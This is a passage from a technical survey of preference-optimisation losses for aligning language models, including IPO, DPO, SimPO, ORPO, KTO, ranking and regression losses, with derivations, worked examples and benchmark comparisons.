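A policy could learn to satisfy this equation by minimising the squared difference between the two sides. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that, if μ and π_ref cover the same responses, this squared loss has exactly one minimum, at π\*. But nobody knows the average win rates. The dataset contains only labels I(y, y′), equal to 1 if the rater chose y and 0 if the rater chose y′. IPO uses the label instead:

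E[(h(y, y′) − I(y, y′)/τ)²]

The two losses differ only by a constant. To see why, write h(y, y′) = g(y) − g(y′), with g = log(π/π_ref). Expanding the squares gives the same h² in both, so only the cross terms matter. With the label, the average of h·I is

E[g(y) p(y ≻ μ)] − E[g(y′) (1 − p(y′ ≻ μ))] = E[g(y) (2p(y ≻ μ) − 1)]

With the true win rates, the average of h·[p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)] is 2E[g(y) p(y ≻ μ)] − 2E[g(y)] E[p(y ≻ μ)]. The average of p(y ≻ μ) over μ is ½, because one of the two responses wins every comparison, so this simplifies to 2E[g(y) p(y ≻ μ)] − E[g(y)], the same expression as before. The argument requires both responses to be drawn independently from μ.

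Each comparison can enter the loss in either order. With the winner first, the gap is h and the label is 1. With the loser first, the gap is −h and the label is 0. Averaging the two gives

½(h − 1/τ)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

and dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

L = (h − 1/(2τ))²

Every comparison therefore pulls the gap towards the same target, 1/(2τ). Weaker preferences still produce a smaller gap, because each response wins some of the comparisons and the opposing targets partly cancel when averaged. Tang and colleagues write the loss as (βh − 1)², which has the same minimum if β = 2τ. This multiplies the gradient by 4τ², making it 25 times smaller at τ = 0.1, so a learning rate that suits one form may not suit the other.

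### When one response always wins

If every rater chooses C over A, the DPO loss has no finite minimum, and the optimal policy gives A zero probability for every β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic.

This can happen even when raters disagree. If 80% of people prefer C and the dataset contains three labels for the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three favour C. With only one label per pair, the labels for each pair are always unanimous.

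The squared loss reaches its minimum at a margin of 1/(2τ). With τ = 1, this happens when the odds of C against A have risen by a factor of e^0.5, from 0.40 to 0.66. Tang and colleagues compare the losses using three responses, a uniform reference policy and raters who always prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and the first to the third. Losses that keep decreasing as the margin grows, including the logistic loss, push the first response's probability towards 1 at any β, but the squared and hinge losses do not. For IPO with τ = 1, the optimal probabilities of the three responses are 0.448, 0.321 and 0.230.

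In two-stage RLHF, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite rewards that would best fit the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting protects the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although stopping training early can partly replace it.

IPO's fixed target has its own drawbacks. With one label per pair, the target gap is the same whether the winning response is slightly better or the losing one is dangerous nonsense. And because the gap is relative to the reference policy, a pair can have zero loss and still be in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens whenever the reference policy favours the losing response by a log-odds of more than 1/(2τ). In the sky example, the reference policy favours A over C by log 2.5, or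 0.92, so at zero loss A remains more likely than C unless τ is below 0.55. IPO also shares a weakness of DPO, in that it controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each one moves, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes.

### Noisy labels and label smoothing

If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model but mistakenly reverse 10% of their labels at random, the share who appear to choose C over A falls from 88.1% to 80.5%, and the gap in implicit reward that DPO fits to this pair falls from 2 to 1.42. The gaps between C and B and between B and A each fall from 1 to 0.78. These two gaps add up to about 1.55, not 1.42, so no Bradley–Terry reward fits the noisy preferences exactly.

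Label smoothing is a standard remedy for overconfident classifiers. Applied to DPO, it treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh)

For a pair with a unanimous label, this loss is lowest at βh = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 when ε is 0.1, so it gives DPO a finite target, much as the squared loss does. However, it does not undo the effect of noise in the labels. For the noisy comparisons of C and A, smoothing with ε = 0.1 would shrink the fitted gap further, from 1.42 to 1.07.

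To correct for the noise, one can subtract the expected effect of the reversed labels instead of adding it:

L = −[(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh)] / (1 − 2ε)

With enough labels and the right ε, this correction restores the gap of 2. But for a pair with only one label, the corrected loss has no lower bound, because it subtracts −log σ(−βh), which grows without limit as the gap widens. With ε = 0.1, the slope is still −0.125 even at a very large gap. Smoothing is therefore safer when each pair has one label, and the correction makes more sense when many labels, or a model with shared parameters, average out the errors.

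Random reversals affect IPO more simply. Reversing a fraction ε of comparisons multiplies every difference in average win rate by 1 − 2ε. Reversing 10% of comparisons therefore has the same effect on the optimum as raising τ by a quarter, and lowering τ by a fifth cancels it. This holds only if all comparisons are equally likely to be reversed, and real raters probably make more mistakes on close or difficult pairs.

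The slopes in the first table show how strongly a single wrong label can affect a policy that already ranks the pair correctly. If the correct answer leads by 5 and the label is reversed, u is −5. The size of the slope is then about 1 for the logistic and hinge losses, 12 for the squared loss, 148 for the exponential loss and 0.013 for the Savage loss. The small slope of the Savage loss fits its reputation for robustness to outliers in ordinary classification, but it also means that a correct label has just as little effect when the policy strongly prefers the wrong answer.

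### Losses without a reference policy

Comparing the policy with π_ref requires keeping a second model in memory or computing its probabilities in advance. Several losses avoid this comparison, but they need another way to keep the policy from drifting.

The original SLiC loss for human preferences is one of them, although the version in Tang and colleagues' family has a reference policy. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied the hinge to plain log-probabilities and added a supervised term:

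L = max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_target|x)

The target can be a human-written summary or the model's own best output. The supervised term is meant to keep the policy near the fine-tuned model, and Zhao and colleagues say that a KL penalty performed similarly in earlier work.

They tested the method on Reddit summaries with a model of 770 million parameters. It wrote eight summaries per post, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on human comparisons, chose the winners and losers for training. People preferred the results to those of Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time. When a model that scored summaries one at a time replaced the ranking model, the figure was 56%, which was not statistically significant. The PPO summaries were somewhat shorter, and at equal length the two methods performed about the same.

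ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, combines supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with an observation about supervised training. When they fine-tuned a small model only on the preferred responses from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, the rejected responses became more likely too. The loss therefore adds a penalty:

L = −log P(y_w|x) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x))

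P is the geometric average of the token probabilities, and the odds are P/(1 − P). For example, if P is 0.6 for the winner and 0.4 for the loser, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, so their ratio is 2.25.

ORPO's supervised term pulls the policy towards the preferred responses in the dataset, not towards the starting model. In the sky example, if both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the preferred response is A 35% of the time, B 34% and C 30%. Imitating the preferred responses would already improve on the reference policy. But the loss has no term that preserves what the starting model could do, so the policy can lose some of those abilities if the preferred responses are poor or cover few kinds of prompt.

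Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the supervised term as well. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses the average log-probability per token as its implicit reward and adds a margin γ:

L = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Dividing by it compensates for the low total probabilities of long responses. A 10-token response with a log-probability of −20 averages −2 per token, and a 40-token response with a log-probability of −60 averages −1.5, so the longer one is less likely overall but has the higher reward.

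Meng and colleagues chose this reward because it is close to the quantity that guides text generation. They found that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO trains the model directly to produce that order, so it gives the most weight to pairs the model ranks in the wrong order, whereas DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training.

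With the margin, SimPO's model is no longer a proper probability model, because the predicted chances that y beats y′ and that y′ beats y add up to less than 1. The margin also exaggerates preferences. When raters choose C over A 88.1% of the time, the difference in reward settles at 2 without a margin and at 2.88 with γ = 1. Meng and colleagues found that raising the margin improved the responses up to a point and then made them worse.

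The SimPO loss has no term that replaces the KL penalty. Meng and colleagues instead rely on a small learning rate, a varied dataset and the tendency of large models to retain what they know, and they report that the KL divergence stayed low in their experiments. It may not stay low if a developer trains for longer or on narrower data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO in aggressive training, though it gives no measurements.

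Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, note that SimPO amounts to assuming a uniform reference policy. It therefore has the same drawback as DPO without π_ref, which gives random strings the same starting weight as sensible sentences.

### Comparisons with careful tuning

Papers that propose new losses usually report that they beat DPO. Hong and colleagues report that Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, won 6.35% of comparisons with GPT-4 after ORPO and 0.78% after supervised training and DPO. Their DPO version of Llama 2 produced text that they could not evaluate, which suggests a failed training run more than a weakness of the loss. Their ORPO version of Mistral scored 0.34 percentage points higher than Zephyr-β, a comparable and well-made DPO model, and each score had a standard error of about 1 point.

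Meng and colleagues made a broader comparison and tuned the competing methods too. The first two columns below show their results for a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained on comparisons from UltraFeedback. The last column comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues, who used Llama 3.1 8B and the same datasets. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both measure how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed competitor, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

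| Method | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 8.4% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 7.3% | not tested |
| IPO | 11.8% | 7.5% | 19.1% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 7.0% | 20.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 19.0% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 21.5% |

The ranking of the methods seems to depend heavily on who tuned them. SimPO is far ahead in Meng and colleagues' results, but in the last column the four methods are within 2.5 points of one another, and each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for every method. When they repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B, IPO came first on AlpacaEval 2, where Meng and colleagues had placed it well behind DPO and SimPO.

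Tuning alone was not enough for ORPO. Its original one-stage form scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B. When Gorbatovski and colleagues did the supervised training first and then used only the odds-ratio term, it scored 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Adding a β parameter to the odds-ratio term gained a further 3.5 points in their main experiment. The improvement from separating the two stages weakens the case for merging them, although the odds ratio itself works well.

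Tang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the shape of f. They trained summarisation models with each loss in their family over a wide range of β, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth for quality. With every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, peaking at about the same height and KL divergence. The best β was about 1 for the squared loss and its truncated variant, and about 10 for most of the others. The exponential loss was one of these others, even though it restrains the policy as strongly as the squared loss does near zero, so behaviour at large gaps probably matters more. In another test, which used PaLM 2 to evaluate 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally, and choosing β well mattered more than choosing f.

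On an easy task, the choice of loss can make almost no difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to summarise Reddit posts with eight methods. Seven of them won 90% to 93% of comparisons, while the supervised model won 36%.

Dropping the reference policy hurt performance when the supervised stage was short. When that stage used 1% to 5% of the UltraChat data, DPO and IPO did better than SimPO and ORPO, which have no reference policy. With about 10% or more, every method reached at least 95% of its full-data score.

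The clearest difference Gorbatovski and colleagues found was between pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between two responses' scores, and pointwise losses, which push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the four pointwise methods scored 13.5% to 17.3%. The pairwise methods also did better on every measure with Mistral 7B, but there was no clear difference with the 3-billion-parameter model. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a pointwise loss uses up some of the model's capacity by moving the scores of pairs already in the right order. If so, pointwise methods would do worse mainly on tasks of medium difficulty, where the model has enough capacity to make those changes but not enough left over for the harder pairs.

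## Losses for scores, approvals and rankings

Developers can convert approvals, rankings and scores into pairs, but this often discards information, so researchers have designed loss functions for each form of feedback.

### Approvals of single responses

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only one label per response, good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *KTO*. With r̂ for the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref), the loss is

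L = λ_D [1 − σ(r̂ − z)] for a good response

L = λ_U [1 − σ(z − r̂)] for a bad response

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count. The reference point z is β KL(π‖π_ref), the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. Raising the probability of a desirable response therefore helps only if its implicit reward rises above that average.

Computing z exactly would require new samples at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a batch with another prompt's response, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative result with zero. This estimate is biased but takes little compute, and they treat it as a constant during training.

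A plainer approach is to train a binary classifier whose score is the implicit reward. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) do this in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, with the cross-entropy loss

L = −log σ(r̂ − δ) for a good response

L = −log σ(δ − r̂) for a bad response

where δ is halfway between the average implicit rewards of the good and the bad responses. The two losses treat difficult examples very differently. For a good response, the upward push on r̂ is:

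| r̂ minus the reference point | KTO, λ_D = 1 | Classifier loss |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

KTO has almost no training effect on a response labelled good if the policy has become much less likely to produce it. This limits the harm from mislabelled examples, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also prevent the policy from learning from examples that are correctly labelled but hard to learn.

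The losses also have different minima. Suppose a share p of raters approve of a response, and hold z and δ fixed. The classifier loss is lowest when σ(r̂ − δ) = p, so r̂ − δ recovers the log-odds of approval. The average KTO loss with equal weights is p + (1 − 2p) σ(r̂ − z), which has no minimum at any finite reward. KTO keeps raising the reward of a response if more than half of raters approve of it and keeps lowering it if fewer than half do.

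With unequal weights, the dividing line moves from ½ to λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). If λ_U is twice λ_D, KTO encourages only responses that more than two-thirds of raters like. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio λ_D n_D/(λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad examples. When this ratio is 1, the dividing line is the approval rate of the whole dataset. They suggest giving bad examples more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

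Jung and colleagues prove that the classifier loss on a good and a bad response to the same prompt is always greater than the DPO loss on that pair. Write a = r̂_w − δ and b = δ − r̂_l, so that a + b is the gap between the implicit rewards. Then

(1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−(a+b)) > 1 + e^(−(a+b))

and taking logarithms gives the classifier loss on the left and the DPO loss on the right. Reducing the classifier loss therefore lowers a ceiling on the DPO loss, but the two losses can still have different minima. Suppose that raters compare only C and A from the sky example, that 88.1% choose C, and that a developer labels each winner good and each loser bad. The classifier loss puts C's implicit reward 2 above δ and A's 2 below it. The gap is 4, compared with 2 for DPO, so β would have to be twice as large to give the same policy.

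In real approval data, good and bad responses may come from different kinds of prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most of the thumbs up will come from writing prompts and most of the thumbs down from coding prompts, so the classifier may learn to tell writing from coding rather than good responses from bad. Jung and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to bad responses whose prompts resemble those of good responses.

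### What prospect theory does and does not justify

KTO takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people choose between monetary gambles. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra dollar matters less the farther the outcome is from that point. Losses also weigh about 2.25 times as much as equal gains for the median person.

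KTO borrows prospect theory's reference point and the flattening on both sides of it. It replaces Kahneman and Tversky's power function with the logistic function, which is numerically more stable. By default λ_D and λ_U are equal, so standard KTO has no loss aversion. Its "outcome" is a ratio of probabilities, which raters never see. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly judge text differently from gambles. Prospect theory is therefore a reason to try this shape of loss, but only experiments can show whether it works.

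Ethayarajh and colleagues tested variants on the 7-billion-parameter supervised model behind Zephyr-β, with one pass through UltraFeedback. The scores are percentages on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without z | 49.5 | 49.0 |
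| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with no flattening at all | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The version with log σ is close to the classifier loss, so these results favour KTO's flatter shape. Jung and colleagues found the opposite on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, where KTO gained only about half as much over the supervised model as DPO did, while the classifier loss with its δ did roughly as well as DPO, and in some cases better. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that pairwise losses beat pointwise ones on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, which is another reason not to generalise from the table.

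KTO's stronger advantage is that it can use data DPO cannot. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed 90% of the good examples from a dataset, raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and still got a better Llama 7B model than DPO produced with complete pairs. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. Mistral 7B trained with KTO on the remaining data won 63% of comparisons with the human-written targets, compared with 60% when trained with DPO on the full pairs, though the margins of error overlap.

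*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also argues that KTO handles disagreement between raters better than DPO. Suppose 60% of raters prefer C to A, and the reference policy's odds of C against A are 0.4. DPO with β = 1 raises those odds only to 0.6, so the policy still produces A, the minority's choice, more often. A KTO update favours the majority's choice. But DPO's result follows from the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy, so KTO's behaviour is an advantage only if the developer has little trust in the reference policy.

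### Rankings as repeated choice

A ranking can be treated as a series of choices. The rater picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If each choice follows the Luce rule, with probabilities proportional to e^r, the probability of ranking K responses in the order y₁, y₂, …, y_K is

P = Π_k exp(r_k) / [exp(r_k) + exp(r_{k+1}) + … + exp(r_K)]

where k runs from 1 to K − 1, because the last response needs no choice. This is the Plackett–Luce model. For two responses there is one factor, e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), which is the Bradley–Terry model. In the sky example, the rater picks C first with probability 7.389/11.107 = 0.665 and then B over A with probability 0.731, so the ranking C, B, A has a probability of 0.486.

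Replacing r with the implicit reward turns this into a direct alignment loss:

L = −Σ_k log [exp(r̂_k) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r̂_j)]

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that β log Z(x) cancels at every stage, as it does for a pair. *C2-DPO* (2025) writes the loss as K − 1 ordinary cross-entropy terms, each with the next response in the ranking as the correct answer.

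Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs instead. For the ranking C, B, A, treating the three pairs as independent gives a probability of 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471. It also assigns a 12.7% probability to cyclic results, such as C over B, B over A and A over C, which no ranking can contain. Both methods recover the same rewards from enough data if the Plackett–Luce model is correct, but they weight individual examples differently. At the reference policy, the three pairs push C up by 1 and A down by 1, with no net effect on B. The ranking loss pushes C up by 0.67, B up by 0.17 and A down by 0.83.

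Exact rankings are expensive to collect, and raters may not think hard about the order of the worst responses. LiPO, as described in *Follow the Winners* (2026), therefore weights each pair by how much it contributes to a chosen measure of ranking quality. *STAIF* (2026) uses only the first choice, keeping just the first factor of the Plackett–Luce formula, which is the probability that the best response beats all the others. This also suits data like that of Ziegler and colleagues, whose labellers picked the best of four texts.

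Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, extend this to a set of accepted responses and a set of rejected ones:

L = −log [Σ_accepted exp(r̂) / Σ_all exp(r̂)]

This is the DPO loss when each set has one member. With larger sets, one accepted response can satisfy the loss for all of them. Suppose two accepted responses have implicit rewards of 5 and −5 and a rejected one has 0. The loss is only 0.007, although the policy has learned to avoid one of the accepted responses. A stricter loss, based on the probability that both accepted responses rank above the rejected one, would be 5.0 here. Computing it requires adding up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of every order that fits the labels. *Mult-DPO* (2026) calls this sum infeasible even for sets of moderate size and uses an approximation instead.

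### What comparisons leave out of scores

Suppose that a grader gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 2. Another grader gives them 0, 0.1 and 5. If a developer records only which response is better, both graders produce the same labels: C over B, B over A and C over A. But with β = 1 the optimal policies are far apart:

| Scores of A, B, C | Optimal policy for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |
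| 0, 0.1, 5 | 0.016, 0.011, 0.973 |

If labels record only which answer is better, no loss can recover from them how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a version of this for choosing between whole models. Suppose one model gives a better answer to a medical question and another gives a better-worded answer to a history question. One developer cares more about the medical error and another cares more about the wording, so they prefer different models, but both would label the individual answers identically. An algorithm given only the labels must choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

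Few pairs have many labels, but when one does, the Bradley–Terry model can estimate the size of the difference between the two responses from how often raters disagree. Whitfill and Slocum object that disagreement measures how obvious a difference is, which need not match how much it matters. For example, nearly everyone would reject a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, though the medical advice matters far more.

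### Losses that keep the size of the difference

One remedy is to add a margin that depends on the scores. Let g be the gap between the implicit rewards of the better and the worse response, and Δ the gap between their scores. The loss becomes

L = −log σ(g − Δ)

DPO with an offset (ODPO) uses a margin of this kind. Another remedy is to make the implicit rewards reproduce the score gap by regression:

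L = (g − Δ)²

IPO's squared loss has the same form but gives every pair the same target. For the scores of 0, 0.1 and 5, the first gradient step from the reference policy widens g with these strengths:

| Pair | Δ | DPO | Margin | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.2 |
| C over B | 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 9.8 |
| C over A | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 10 |

At the start of training, the margin loss gives important pairs at most twice the gradient of trivial ones. Like DPO, it also keeps widening the gap if the label never changes. Regression stops changing the gap when it equals Δ, and if the scores are accurate, its minimum is π\*. However, its gradient grows with the error, so one very inaccurate score can distort training much more than it could under the margin loss.

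REBEL, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the regression in rounds. In each round, the previous round's policy replaces π_ref and generates new responses, whose rewards are used to compute Δ. An exact solution multiplies the policy by exp(r/β) in every round, so ten rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. Without a penalty for leaving the original model, the policy would move towards the maximum reward.

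Scores can also serve as soft targets for a group of responses. InfoNCA, as Gupta and colleagues describe it, converts the scores S into probabilities proportional to exp(S/τ) and uses cross-entropy to train the implicit rewards to match them. It has the same minimum as the regression, apart from the scale τ.

Direct reward optimisation (DRO) can train on a single scored response per prompt. It also learns a value V(x) for each prompt, in place of β log Z(x), and minimises (r − V(x) − r̂)². *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) traces DRO to the same relation between reward and policy that DPO uses.

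All these losses need meaningful scores, and Whitfill and Slocum argue that a scale of 1 to 5 does not provide them, because nothing makes a 5 worth five times as much as a 1. They instead asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. The labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and each pair took only about 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. The payments were hypothetical, so the labellers had nothing to lose by naming a careless figure.

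Whitfill and Slocum compared DPO with the regression loss in three experiments. In a small test where labellers could judge whole models that differed on just three prompts, regression picked the better model 90% of the time and DPO 83%. In a simulation, a Mistral 7B model trained on exact reward gaps earned about 50% more reward than one trained only on the signs of those gaps. This shows how much information is lost by keeping only the signs, but real labellers are much noisier than the simulated feedback.

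The third experiment used the payments themselves. Both methods ranked about 51% of held-out pairs correctly, barely better than chance. When the researchers weighted the pairs by payment, regression reached 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, at 66.7% against 55.6%, which fits the idea that regression gives less weight to minor improvements.

### Several objectives and limits

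A developer may want responses to be helpful, safe and short, with a separate reward for each. The simplest objective adds them with weights:

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

The optimal policy has the same exponential form as before, with this sum as the reward. The weights determine the trade-offs between qualities, and they are hard to choose without knowing what results they will produce.

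A constraint lets the developer specify a result instead. For a second reward s and a threshold b, the problem is to maximise E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[s] ≥ b. The usual method introduces a multiplier μ ≥ 0 and maximises

E[r] + μ(E[s] − b) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Training raises μ when the average of s is below b and lowers it when the average is above b. For any fixed μ, this is the same as maximising the weighted sum r + μs.

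Suppose that A and B in the sky example are short, C is long, and at least 60% of answers must be short. Without this constraint, the optimal policy gives short answers only 47% of the time. At μ = 0.52, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.23, 0.37 and 0.40, which just meets the constraint, and expected reward falls from 1.35 to 1.17. Such a constraint applies only to the average, so a policy could meet a safety threshold and still produce some dangerous responses.

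Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, warns that methods based on multipliers often oscillate or fail to enforce the limits reliably. His alternative for language models also maximises one objective and keeps the others above thresholds, but updates the policy with a closed-form solution. Haldar and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback by adding losses, weighting the loss for human preference pairs by λ and the loss for rewards by 1 − λ.

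### Rubrics and lists of tests

A rubric breaks quality down into criteria that a person, a program or another model can check separately. A rubric for the sky question might award five points for explaining how air scatters light, two for clarity and one for brevity. The total is a weighted sum, so an answer that is clear and brief but wrong would still get three points out of eight.

A program's results on separate tests can also be combined in different ways. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three programs and three tests. The first program passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. A reward given only for passing every test is zero for all three, so a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from them. A reward based on the share of tests passed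 ranks the first program above the second, although each passes a test that the other fails.

The POLPO method uses only comparisons in which one response passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. In the example, only the first and third programs can be compared this way, and the first is preferred. POLPO then maximises the total Plackett–Luce probability of all the rankings that agree with these comparisons. In the example, the probabilities of the three such rankings add up to σ(r̂₁ − r̂₃), which does not depend on the second program.

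The table shows the percentage of problems for which a response met every requirement. The first two columns are for short Python problems, and the last is for prompts with one to five instructions about content or format. All the models are from the Qwen3 family:

| Method | Python, 0.6B model | Python, 4B model | Instructions, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 62.4 | 27.1 |
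| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 41.5 | 66.5 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, share of checks passed | 42.5 | 66.6 | 57.1 |
| DPO on the same comparisons as POLPO | 39.7 | 66.3 | 61.0 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 61.3 |

POLPO came first in every column, but its lead was small for the larger model on Python and negligible over DPO on instructions. A smaller experiment shows most clearly how averages can mislead. A policy had to assemble a short program that passed 60 tests. In one version, training on the share of tests passed reached an average of 98%, but the chance of passing one particular test was only 0.03%.

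POLPO learns nothing from a group in which no response strictly improves on another, and this becomes more common as the number of checks grows. If responses pass each check independently half the time, one response improves on the other in 59% of pairs with three checks, 11% with ten and 0.6% with twenty. Real checks overlap, so the problem is less severe in practice. Yamashita and colleagues used only checks that a program can carry out, so their results do not show how well the method handles a grader's mistakes on a more subjective rubric.

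### Rewards for intermediate steps

A reward for the final answer applies equally to every step of a solution. If the first two steps of a four-step proof are right and the third is wrong, GRPO gives all four the same negative advantage. *Step-KTO* (2025) adds good-or-bad feedback on each reasoning step to KTO's loss on the final answer. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly uses feedback on individual functions in code.

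Adding a point for every correct step changes which behaviour maximises the reward. A solution with three correct steps and a correct answer would earn four points, including one for the answer, while a solution with ten trivial but correct steps and a wrong answer would earn ten.

A safer reward for a step is the change in the estimated chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose this chance starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 and 0.8 after the first two steps, falls to 0.1 after the third and ends at 0. The rewards for the four steps are then 0.2, 0.1, −0.7 and −0.1. If training uses these rewards as advantages, it encourages the first two steps and discourages the last two, the third much more strongly. The rewards add up to −0.5, the final result minus the starting estimate, so a policy cannot increase its total by padding its solution. The estimates have to come from a trained network or from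 many sampled continuations of each step, which takes more computation than checking the answer.

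## Preferences that no single reward can represent

Most losses for comparisons assume that one reward function can describe what raters want. This assumption fails when preferences form a cycle, because no ranking of the responses can fit them. It also fails when groups of people want different things. A single reward may then fit the pooled data without describing anyone's preferences.

### How cycles arise

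A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose that a third of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of the group then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X.

Disagreement between raters can only produce fairly weak cycles if each rater has a consistent ranking. Such a rater agrees with at most two of the three links in a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so the shares of raters who agree with each link add up to at most 2, and the weakest link's share cannot exceed two-thirds. The same limit applies if each rater's ranking varies at random from one occasion to the next, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A stronger cycle requires individual raters whose own choices are cyclic, perhaps because they judge each pair by a different quality.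 *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Amos Tversky from 1969, which found that different factors influence people's decisions and make them inconsistent.

### One cycle, two solutions

Suppose that raters prefer X to Y 90% of the time, Y to Z 90% of the time, and Z to X 60% of the time. A rater who ranks the three consistently can hold at most two of these preferences, so if every rater were consistent, the shares would add up to at most 200%. They add up to 240%, so some raters must be inconsistent.

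If the data contain each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when each response's expected wins equal its actual wins. X wins 0.9 of its comparisons with Y and 0.4 of those with Z, which makes 1.3. The totals for Y and Z are 1.0 and 0.7. Rewards of 0.417, 0 and −0.417 reproduce these totals, since σ(0.417) + σ(0.834) = 1.3, but they get every individual pair wrong:

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Bradley–Terry fit |
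|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.90 | 0.603 |
| Y over Z | 0.90 | 0.603 |
| Z over X | 0.60 | 0.303 |

Without a KL penalty, a policy that maximises this reward always answers X, although raters prefer Z to X 60% of the time. Always answering Y or Z has a worse worst case, because raters prefer X to Y 90% of the time and Y to Z 90% of the time.

A policy can avoid losing by mixing its answers. Let it choose X, Y and Z with probabilities 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. An opponent who always answers X then wins

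4/9 × 0.5 + 1/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0.4 = 0.5

of the comparisons, counting a comparison of X with itself as half a win. The same calculation gives 0.5 for Y and for Z, so no opponent can beat this policy more than half the time. Each probability is proportional to how lopsided the comparison between the other two responses is. Y gets only 1/9 because raters are nearly evenly split between X and Z.

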